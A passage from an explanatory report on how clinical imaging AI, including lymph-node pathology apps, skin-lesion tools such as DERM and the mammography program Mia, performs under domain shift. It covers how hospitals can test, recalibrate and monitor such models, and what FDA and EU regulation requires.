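This happened on a small scale in Utrecht. In the group with the app, it outlined 18 of 25 metastases and the pathologists recorded 15. One they missed was a micrometastasis that the app had outlined in yellow and orange, colours that usually marked false alarms. The app missed one other micrometastasis, which lay in tissue burnt during surgery and was invisible on the H&E slide. The cytokeratin stain revealed both, so the patients still received the right diagnosis.

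The trial could not measure how often the app led a pathologist to diagnose cancer where there was none, because nobody checked positive diagnoses with a further stain. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same app by Challa and colleagues, in which one of three pathologists made one such error in 102 cases.

Using an app for a disease it was not designed for can increase pathologists' workload. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* describes a test of an algorithm developed for breast and colon cancer. The algorithm outlined every micrometastasis and macrometastasis visible on the H&E slides, but pathologists had to review a median of 128 outlines per case.

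### Skin-lesion algorithms in two clinics

Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (2023), tested two algorithms at referral centres in Australia and Austria, using a phone with a simple optical attachment. One was new and chose among seven diagnoses. The other was an ISIC algorithm that had done well in a large online comparison with human readers. It was probably an entry from the 2018 competition, in which case it was trained on HAM10000.

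The first part of the trial covered 172 suspicious pigmented lesions that doctors were about to remove or biopsy, 84 of which were malignant. The new algorithm was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the specialists (95% interval −6.9 to 9.2). The ISIC algorithm was 11.6 points less accurate than the specialists (3.0 to 20.3). It was 8.7 points more accurate than doctors in training, but the 95% interval for that difference just includes zero.

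The ISIC algorithm's lead over specialists in the online study disappeared in the clinic, but the algorithm may not have become less accurate. The specialists may have done better in the clinic because they could presumably examine the patients. The results may also have changed because the camera was different and every lesion looked suspicious enough to remove.

In the second part, doctors and algorithms decided what to do about 5,696 pigmented lesions on 66 high-risk patients. Only 18 lesions were malignant, so a program that dismissed every lesion would be right 99.7% of the time and miss every cancer. The best version of the new algorithm made the right decision 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points less often than specialists, depending on how Menzies and colleagues scored decisions to monitor a lesion. That difference is 23 to 28 lesions, which is more than the number of cancers.

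As in the patch example, a model with 98% sensitivity and specificity would produce about two false alarms among the lesions in the first part of the trial and 114 in the second. In MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI*, Harald Kittler, one of the trial's investigators, says the algorithm tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) reports that an app for the public, tested on 1,204 pigmented lesions, also flagged too many as suspected melanomas.

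The trial is a limited test of domain shift. Two of HAM10000's creators, Kittler and Tschandl, were investigators in the trial, and most of the dataset's images came from Vienna, so the Austrian clinic was probably not entirely new to the ISIC algorithm. The trial also included only people with fairly light skin.

### DERM in the National Health Service

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, has the most published data from routine use. Staff photograph a lesion with a phone and a dermatoscope, and DERM returns the most dangerous diagnosis whose score passes its threshold, even if a harmless one is more likely. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports results from hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022, for patients whose doctors had urgently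 referred them for suspected skin cancer.

The company replaced version A with version B in April 2022. The table covers 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis. Its third column also includes precancerous lesions and unusual moles.

| Version and hospital | Cancers labelled as cancer | Cancers and other risky lesions referred | Benign lesions not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 96.0% | 93.4% | 49.4% |
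| A, West Suffolk | 99.3% | 94.9% | 40.7% |
| B, Birmingham | 98.9% | 87.4% | 73.4% |
| B, West Suffolk | 100% | 89.5% | 70.1% |

Sensitivity for cancer was high at both hospitals, which suggests that DERM worked well despite the differences between them. Version B spared many more patients with benign lesions a referral, but it referred a smaller share of risky lesions overall, though it still referred every confirmed cancer. The two versions assessed different patients in different months, so the update may not explain all of the change.

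A dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed each case that DERM classified as safe to discharge. With version A, reviewers sent 583 of 1,561 cases to the hospital, where doctors found 12 cancers that DERM would have missed, or about one for every 49 referrals. With version B, they sent 734 of 1,783 and doctors found none. But even if follow-up had found every missed cancer, zero in 1,783 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one missed cancer in 600 cases.

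McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, give more recent figures for 31 referral pathways from December 2023 to November 2025 in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*. DERM recognised 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas and missed about 59. It recognised about 98% of basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, the two most common skin cancers.

DERM correctly classified 87.1% of lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. Lesions that dermatologists find suspicious enough to biopsy are harder for DERM too, so its overall specificity depends heavily on the mix of patients.

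The sensitivity figures may be somewhat too high. If DERM and a dermatologist both call a melanoma benign and nobody takes a biopsy, the melanoma counts as a correctly identified benign lesion. Thomas and colleagues looked for patients who returned with cancer after being discharged and found none, but some could have returned later or gone to another hospital. In the newer data, 22.5% of the lesions DERM assessed had no confirmed outcome.

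The most quoted figure for DERM is its negative predictive value, the share of lesions it clears that are free of the disease. For melanoma, this was 99.9% in the newer data. But melanoma made up only about 2% of the lesions, so a program that cleared every lesion would have scored 97.9%.

Negative predictive value depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions tested, which makes comparisons with doctors difficult. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a report for NHS England, combined earlier studies of dermatologists and compared them with DERM. Clinical Trials Arena gives the negative predictive values as 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person. A test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% would have a negative predictive value of 99.9% if 2% of lesions were melanomas and 98.8% if 15% were. The comparison is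 fair only if melanoma was about equally common in both groups or the report corrected for the difference.

In DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), the maker of DermDx, a competing product, reports that the product found 296 of 298 skin cancers among 1,024 lesions in a blinded NHS study. Cancers made up 29% of those lesions, compared with 11% in the newer DERM data, so the two products were used on quite different groups of patients.

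### Do benchmarks overstate or understate the danger?

Benchmarks arguably make clinical AI look worse than it is. The 2021 baseline on Camelyon17-WILDS misclassified about 30% of patches at a hospital that was probably Utrecht. In the Utrecht trial, the app outlined 40 of 41 metastases larger than isolated tumour cells. The two results measure different things, because the app needs only one outline per metastasis and a pathologist can reject false outlines. But the trial is closer to what happens to a patient.

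Products may also learn from more varied images, which the New York and Swedish studies suggest helps. But neither van Dooijeweert and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues describe the images used to train the products they tested. It is therefore unclear how much better training data contributed to the good results, compared with human review, cautious thresholds and rules about which cases the product may assess. Utrecht also supplied slides to Camelyon, so if Visiopharm trained its app on them, the trial did not test the app at a new hospital.

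Hospitals also tend to install products that have done well in earlier tests, so DERM's record is weak evidence of how an untested model with the same benchmark score would perform. In a 2024 reply to a commentary on their study, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge growing evidence that performance can be lower in routine use than in trials.

Benchmarks can also make a model look safer than it is by leaving out difficult cases. Ling and colleagues' corrected version of Camelyon omits slides that show the effects of earlier cancer treatment, but 42% of the patients in the Utrecht trial had received such treatment. The app made 3.1 false red outlines per slide for treated patients and 0.9 for the others. Isolated tumour cells matter more in treated patients, because doctors count them as remaining disease. The app outlined fewer than half of these cells overall.

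A benchmark with a fixed list of common diagnoses would also leave out rare diseases, such as the 19 rare skin cancers that DERM assessed in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Version A classified three of them as benign. Two of those three were melanomas beneath the skin with no visible change on the surface, and a later review judged them unsuitable for DERM.

Clinical figures can have similar gaps. DERM assessed about 10,900 of the 14,500 cases seen at the two hospitals. Its rules exclude lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 15 mm or hidden by hair, and those on the palms, soles or genitals or under the nails. The palms, soles and nails are where people with dark skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Among the lesions with a final diagnosis, 94 were from people with the two darkest skin types, and only one of those 94 was an invasive cancer.

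Conditions also change after a test ends. Thomas and colleagues found that staff had photographed some lesions with an unapproved dermatoscope that used non-polarised light. Skin Analytics also changed DERM during the study. A benchmark score applies to one version of a model and one set of images, so it can't measure the effect of either change.

The amount of human review is changing too. In October 2026, DERM went live across 18 NHS trusts in south-east England, where it can discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England still recommends a second read for patients with black or brown skin while hospitals collect evidence over three years. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, asks for data on DERM working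 autonomously, including the share of lesions it can assess, in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*.

The earlier results are only a partial guide to this new arrangement. Dermatologists reviewed every lesion in the 2023 to 2025 figures, and in Birmingham and West Suffolk they found the 12 cancers that version A would have discharged. Without a second read, a cancer that DERM wrongly clears will usually be found only if the patient returns.

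## How can a hospital check whether a model works at its site?

A hospital can test a model on its own patients, set a threshold that suits its equipment, and then watch the model's scores for sudden changes. It has to keep watching for as long as it uses the model, because even a routine scanner software upgrade can make the threshold wrong.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers ran Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on past images from a breast-screening service in north-east Scotland. The service had recalled 5.0% of 55,916 women for further tests. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but it would have recalled 47.7% of them at the threshold that its maker, Kheiron, had fixed in advance. Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on the type of mammography machine the service used.

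Kheiron used 16,204 of the screens to choose a higher threshold. Mia's recall rate then jumped on four of the service's five machines, at a different time on each. The technical data stored with the images showed that each jump followed an upgrade of the machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and 23.8% to 38.6% after it. Mia had not changed, and the radiologists' recall rate hardly changed.

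To correct for this, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. The table shows the effect on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to choose the thresholds.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
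| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers. Together, the service's readers had found all 303 of these cancers. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that were found only between screening rounds.

### Testing on local cases

The first check is to run the model on local patients whose diagnoses are known. The more of these patients have cancer, the more precisely the hospital can measure the model's sensitivity. If the model finds 95 of 100 cancers, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 89% to 98%. The table gives the intervals for smaller and larger numbers of cancers, and how many patients a hospital would need to include to get each number. The patient counts assume that 0.8% of screened women have cancer, as in Scotland, and that 31% of sets of lymph nodes contain metastases, as in the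 Utrecht trial.

| Cancers found | 95% interval | Women screened | Sets of lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | 2,500 | 65 |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% | 12,400 | 320 |
| 380 of 400 | 92% to 97% | 49,700 | 1,290 |

Even a test with 100 cancers can miss a real drop in sensitivity. If a model's sensitivity had fallen from 95% to 90%, the confidence interval would exclude the original 95% only about half the time. Extra patches from the same patients add little information, as the ten WILDS test slides showed.

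Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity, since most patients are healthy. When a disease is rare, a hospital can estimate specificity from the share of patients flagged, even without diagnoses. If 0.8% of women screened have cancer and a program recalls 48% of all women screened, at least 98% of its recalls must be false alarms.

A hospital can reach 100 cancers sooner by adding old cases from its archive, but those cases may come from a scanner or software version it no longer uses. In Scotland, there were so few cancers from after the upgrade that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra cases to set the second threshold.

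A silent trial avoids this by running the model on new patients without showing its results to their doctors. A Birmingham screening service ran Mia this way for eight months, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Even in eight months, there were only 78 women with breast cancer among the 416 its human readers recalled.

Silent trials can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys whose performance dropped sharply when its developers first ran it silently. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average instead of 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney improved the AUC only slightly.

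A hospital still needs this step when a model has done well in a large study elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services. Over 39 months of follow-up, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a shift that required a new threshold.

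The results of a local test can also be a reason not to install a product. Radiologists at a screening unit in Derby and Burton found that a mammography program recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. Changing the program's threshold could not have fixed both problems.

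### Resetting the threshold

If the model ranks patients well in the local test but raises too many false alarms or misses too many cancers, the hospital needs a new threshold, which is simple to set with labelled cases. To limit false alarms to 5% of healthy patients, the hospital sorts the scores of its healthy patients and picks the value that 5% of them exceed. It needs cancer cases only to check how many the new threshold would miss.

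Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, describe a method that needs no diagnoses. It assumes that the patients are much the same as before, so the scores should have the same distribution as before. If *F*_new(*s*) is the share of scores on the new scanner that are at or below *s*, and *F*_ref is the same function for the old one, then

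corrected score = *F*_ref⁻¹(*F*_new(*s*)).

For example, if 95% of the new scanner's scores are below 0.30 and 95% of the old scanner's were below 0.11, the method changes 0.30 to 0.11. The old threshold then flags the same share of patients as before.

On mammograms from an unfamiliar make of scanner, the correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. About 250 new cases were enough, and a busy screening service collects that many within days. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images, and refitted the correction each week to the previous two weeks' cases. The refitting quickly restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which had an interest in such a method.

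The correction was also tested on Camelyon17-WILDS, using 5,000 unlabelled patches from each outside hospital. It largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, but the average of the two measures stayed at about 93%. So it changed the mix of false alarms and misses without much affecting their total number.

Camelyon17-WILDS is also a favourable test of the method because prevalence is the same at every hospital in the dataset, and the method fails when prevalence changes. Suppose a perfect model flags the 10% of patients who have a disease, and a clinic where 30% of patients have it then installs the model. The original scores would still be right, but the correction would force the flagged share back to 10%, so the model would miss two-thirds of the patients with the disease.

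A clinic that knows its own prevalence can avoid this by resampling the reference cases to match. The correction doesn't help if the AUC has fallen, because it never changes how the model ranks patients. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against applying it automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can investigate.

### Watching images and scores

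The simplest form of monitoring is to count how many patients the model flags each week on each machine. Suppose a machine screens 200 women a week and the model normally flags 11% of them. The weekly rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a jump to 24% would be nearly six standard deviations above normal and noticeable in the first week. If the hospital combined the counts from five such machines, the same jump on one machine would raise the overall rate by less than three points, which is much easier to overlook.

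Counting alarms works only if the change affects the scores. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* therefore combines two tests, which its authors tried on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. One compares the distributions of the model's scores in old and new images, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The other compares the images' features by calculating

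average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

The result is close to zero if the two sets look alike. A program tests whether it is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the images between the sets many times and repeating the calculation each time.

The two tests detect different changes. With 250 new mammography exams, comparing scores detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while comparing features detected at least 80% with any trained network. On chest X-rays, comparing scores detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. But comparing features missed more than half of the changes in prevalence. With 1,000 new images, the combined test detected over 80% of changes of nearly every kind.

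To find the cause, the program estimates the new prevalence from the scores and resamples the old images to match it. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence. Otherwise, it attributes the shift to a change in the images themselves. With 500 new images, it correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average, but it can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. Its prevalence estimate may also be badly wrong if a scanner has changed the scores, as happened with the dividing cells in the scanner study described earlier.

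Every such test also gives false alarms, here about 5% of the time for most of the datasets. A hospital that tested each machine weekly would get two or three false alarms a year per machine. Even a real shift may not reduce the model's accuracy, so the sensible response to an alarm is to label some recent cases and measure accuracy again.

The hospital needs to label some images even when neither test raises an alarm, because neither can detect annotation shift, which leaves the images and scores unchanged. Castro and colleagues warn that when a disease begins to look different in the body, no correction works without strong assumptions about how its appearance has changed.

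### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence (the probability it gives to its own answers) equals its accuracy, so a hospital could estimate accuracy without diagnoses to check the answers against. But domain shift can make this estimate much too high.

In the earlier staining example, suppose that the model converts a patch's darkness into a tumour probability that is correct for the training hospitals. The table shows what happens when a new hospital stains everything 0.15 darker, and the effect of referring every patch with a confidence below 90% to a pathologist.

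| | Training hospitals | Darker staining |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| Actual accuracy | 93.3% | 74.9% |
| Patches referred | 21% | 27% |
| Errors that referral catches | 81% | 54% |
| Confident errors per 100 patches | 1.3 | 11.6 |

Average confidence falls by less than two points while accuracy falls by more than 18. Referral still catches about half of the errors, but nine times as many confident errors get through. The pathologists' workload rises only slightly, so they would have little reason to suspect a problem.

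A hospital can also run several separately trained networks and count how often they disagree. This reveals errors only where the networks make different mistakes. If they all learned to treat dark purple as a sign of tumour, they would agree on the wrong answer for healthy tissue stained dark purple.

It may help to refer unusual images as well as those the model is uncertain about. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes MedShift, a method that groups a new site's images by how unusual they look. Removing the most unusual groups raised accuracy on the remaining images. The unusual images differed in positioning, noise and image quality. A hospital would still need labelled cases to decide how unusual an image must be before referring it.

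### An auditing agent tested on Camelyon17

Developers can also look for weaknesses before a model reaches a hospital. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, which uses a large language model to plan and run the tests. The user describes where and how the hospital will use the model. ModelAuditor then chooses performance measures and picks suitable image alterations from a list of 22, such as changes in brightness, blur or compression. It applies these to a sample of labelled images, measures how much the model's performance drops and recommends image alterations to use in retraining. An audit took five to ten minutes on a laptop and cost less than 50 cents.

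For Camelyon17, Kuhn and Buettner retrained four kinds of pretrained network with the recommended alterations. The table gives the balanced accuracy at the unseen test hospital, averaged over three runs. AutoAugment is a standard set of alterations developed for everyday photographs.

| Network | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
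| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG-19 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Vision transformer | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |

ModelAuditor's advice helped all four networks, but its lead over AutoAugment was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for ResNet-50. Tailored advice seemed to matter more for skin lesions. When Kuhn and Buettner trained the networks on HAM10000's Vienna images and tested them on those from Queensland, AutoAugment lowered the AUC of three of the four. ModelAuditor's advice raised it for all four, though by very little for the vision transformer.

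The audit was less reliable for judging whether a network was ready for use. ModelAuditor's report described the retrained vision transformer as able to "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". But the network's balanced accuracy was 88.4% at the test hospital, compared with 98.1% on in-distribution images. Simulated changes can miss differences at a real hospital, and Kuhn and Buettner themselves say that monitoring remains necessary.

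A network's probabilities can also be misleading at a new hospital. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for both classes. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.50. A network that was right 74% of the time and always gave its answer a probability of 74% would score about 0.39. The original vision transformer scored 0.48, most likely because it was very confident in many of its wrong answers. A rule that referred only uncertain cases would have missed those errors.

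### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule that an AI device must work at several hospitals before it goes on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 97% of 903 listed devices had used the 510(k) route. On this route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and clinical testing isn't compulsory.

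The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) advises manufacturers on what to submit and how to manage risks throughout a device's life. The advice is not binding, and the document was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its lower-priority list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

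The rules for planned changes are further along. In August 2025, the FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A manufacturer can describe future updates in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each update the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Such a plan could in principle cover new thresholds for new scanners. Without one, a method that automatically corrects a product's scores might count as an unapproved change to the device.

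Once a device is in use, the FDA's public record consists largely of reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. If a program misses a cancer, the cancer may not be found until years later, and perhaps nobody will connect it to the program. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI after they go on sale, but the request imposes no new duties (FDA, 2026).

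In the European Union, skin-lesion software generally falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that analyses tissue slides normally falls under a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which has applied since May 2022. Both regulations require manufacturers to provide evidence of performance and to monitor their products in use, but neither sets a minimum number of test hospitals.

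The EU's AI Act adds requirements on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight for medical AI that needs independent assessment. The version adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force.

### How many cleared devices report tests at several sites?

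Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to classify 1,227 of the FDA's public summaries of AI devices. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose over time from 20% to more than 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing, on patients enrolled during the study, stayed at around 10%. People checked a sample and found that 85% of the summaries labelled as multi-site were labelled correctly, so the true share with multi-site testing may be somewhat lower.

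Summaries of FDA-cleared devices often leave out details about testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found site locations for only 127 of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, with a median of four sites. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices they reviewed, while 218 summaries stated that there had been none. A manufacturer may have done tests that its summary leaves out, but a hospital can't evaluate those tests when choosing a product.

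Stronger kinds of evidence are rarer still. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that 33 of 717 radiology devices had undergone prospective testing. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that by December 2025 researchers had evaluated only three devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no dedicated public list of approved AI devices, which makes comparable figures hard to produce.

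### Should every hospital run its own test?

The Scottish and Google results are a good reason to test at every site. Both systems ranked patients well and had been trained or tested on images from several sources, but both still needed new thresholds. Average results from other hospitals would not have revealed this.

Testing a model locally is hard for small hospitals because they lack the cases and the staff. A hospital that sees 20 relevant cancers a year would need five years to collect 100, and by then it may have replaced its scanner. Someone also has to confirm the diagnoses, extract the images and analyse the results, and many hospitals have nobody with the time or training to do this.

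A small test is still worth doing because it can detect a severe failure, though not a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90%. If a model finds only 12 of 20 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 39% to 78%, which is enough to reject a claim of 95%. Counting alarms per machine takes little work and would have revealed the Scottish problem within weeks.

Small hospitals could also pool their cases, or a national body could set thresholds for each make of scanner and software version. Pooling works best for problems the hospitals share. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 20 cancers each, and a model finds 19 at each of nine hospitals but only 12 at the tenth. The pooled sensitivity is 91.5%, which looks acceptable. The group would have to report each hospital's results separately to notice the failure at the tenth.
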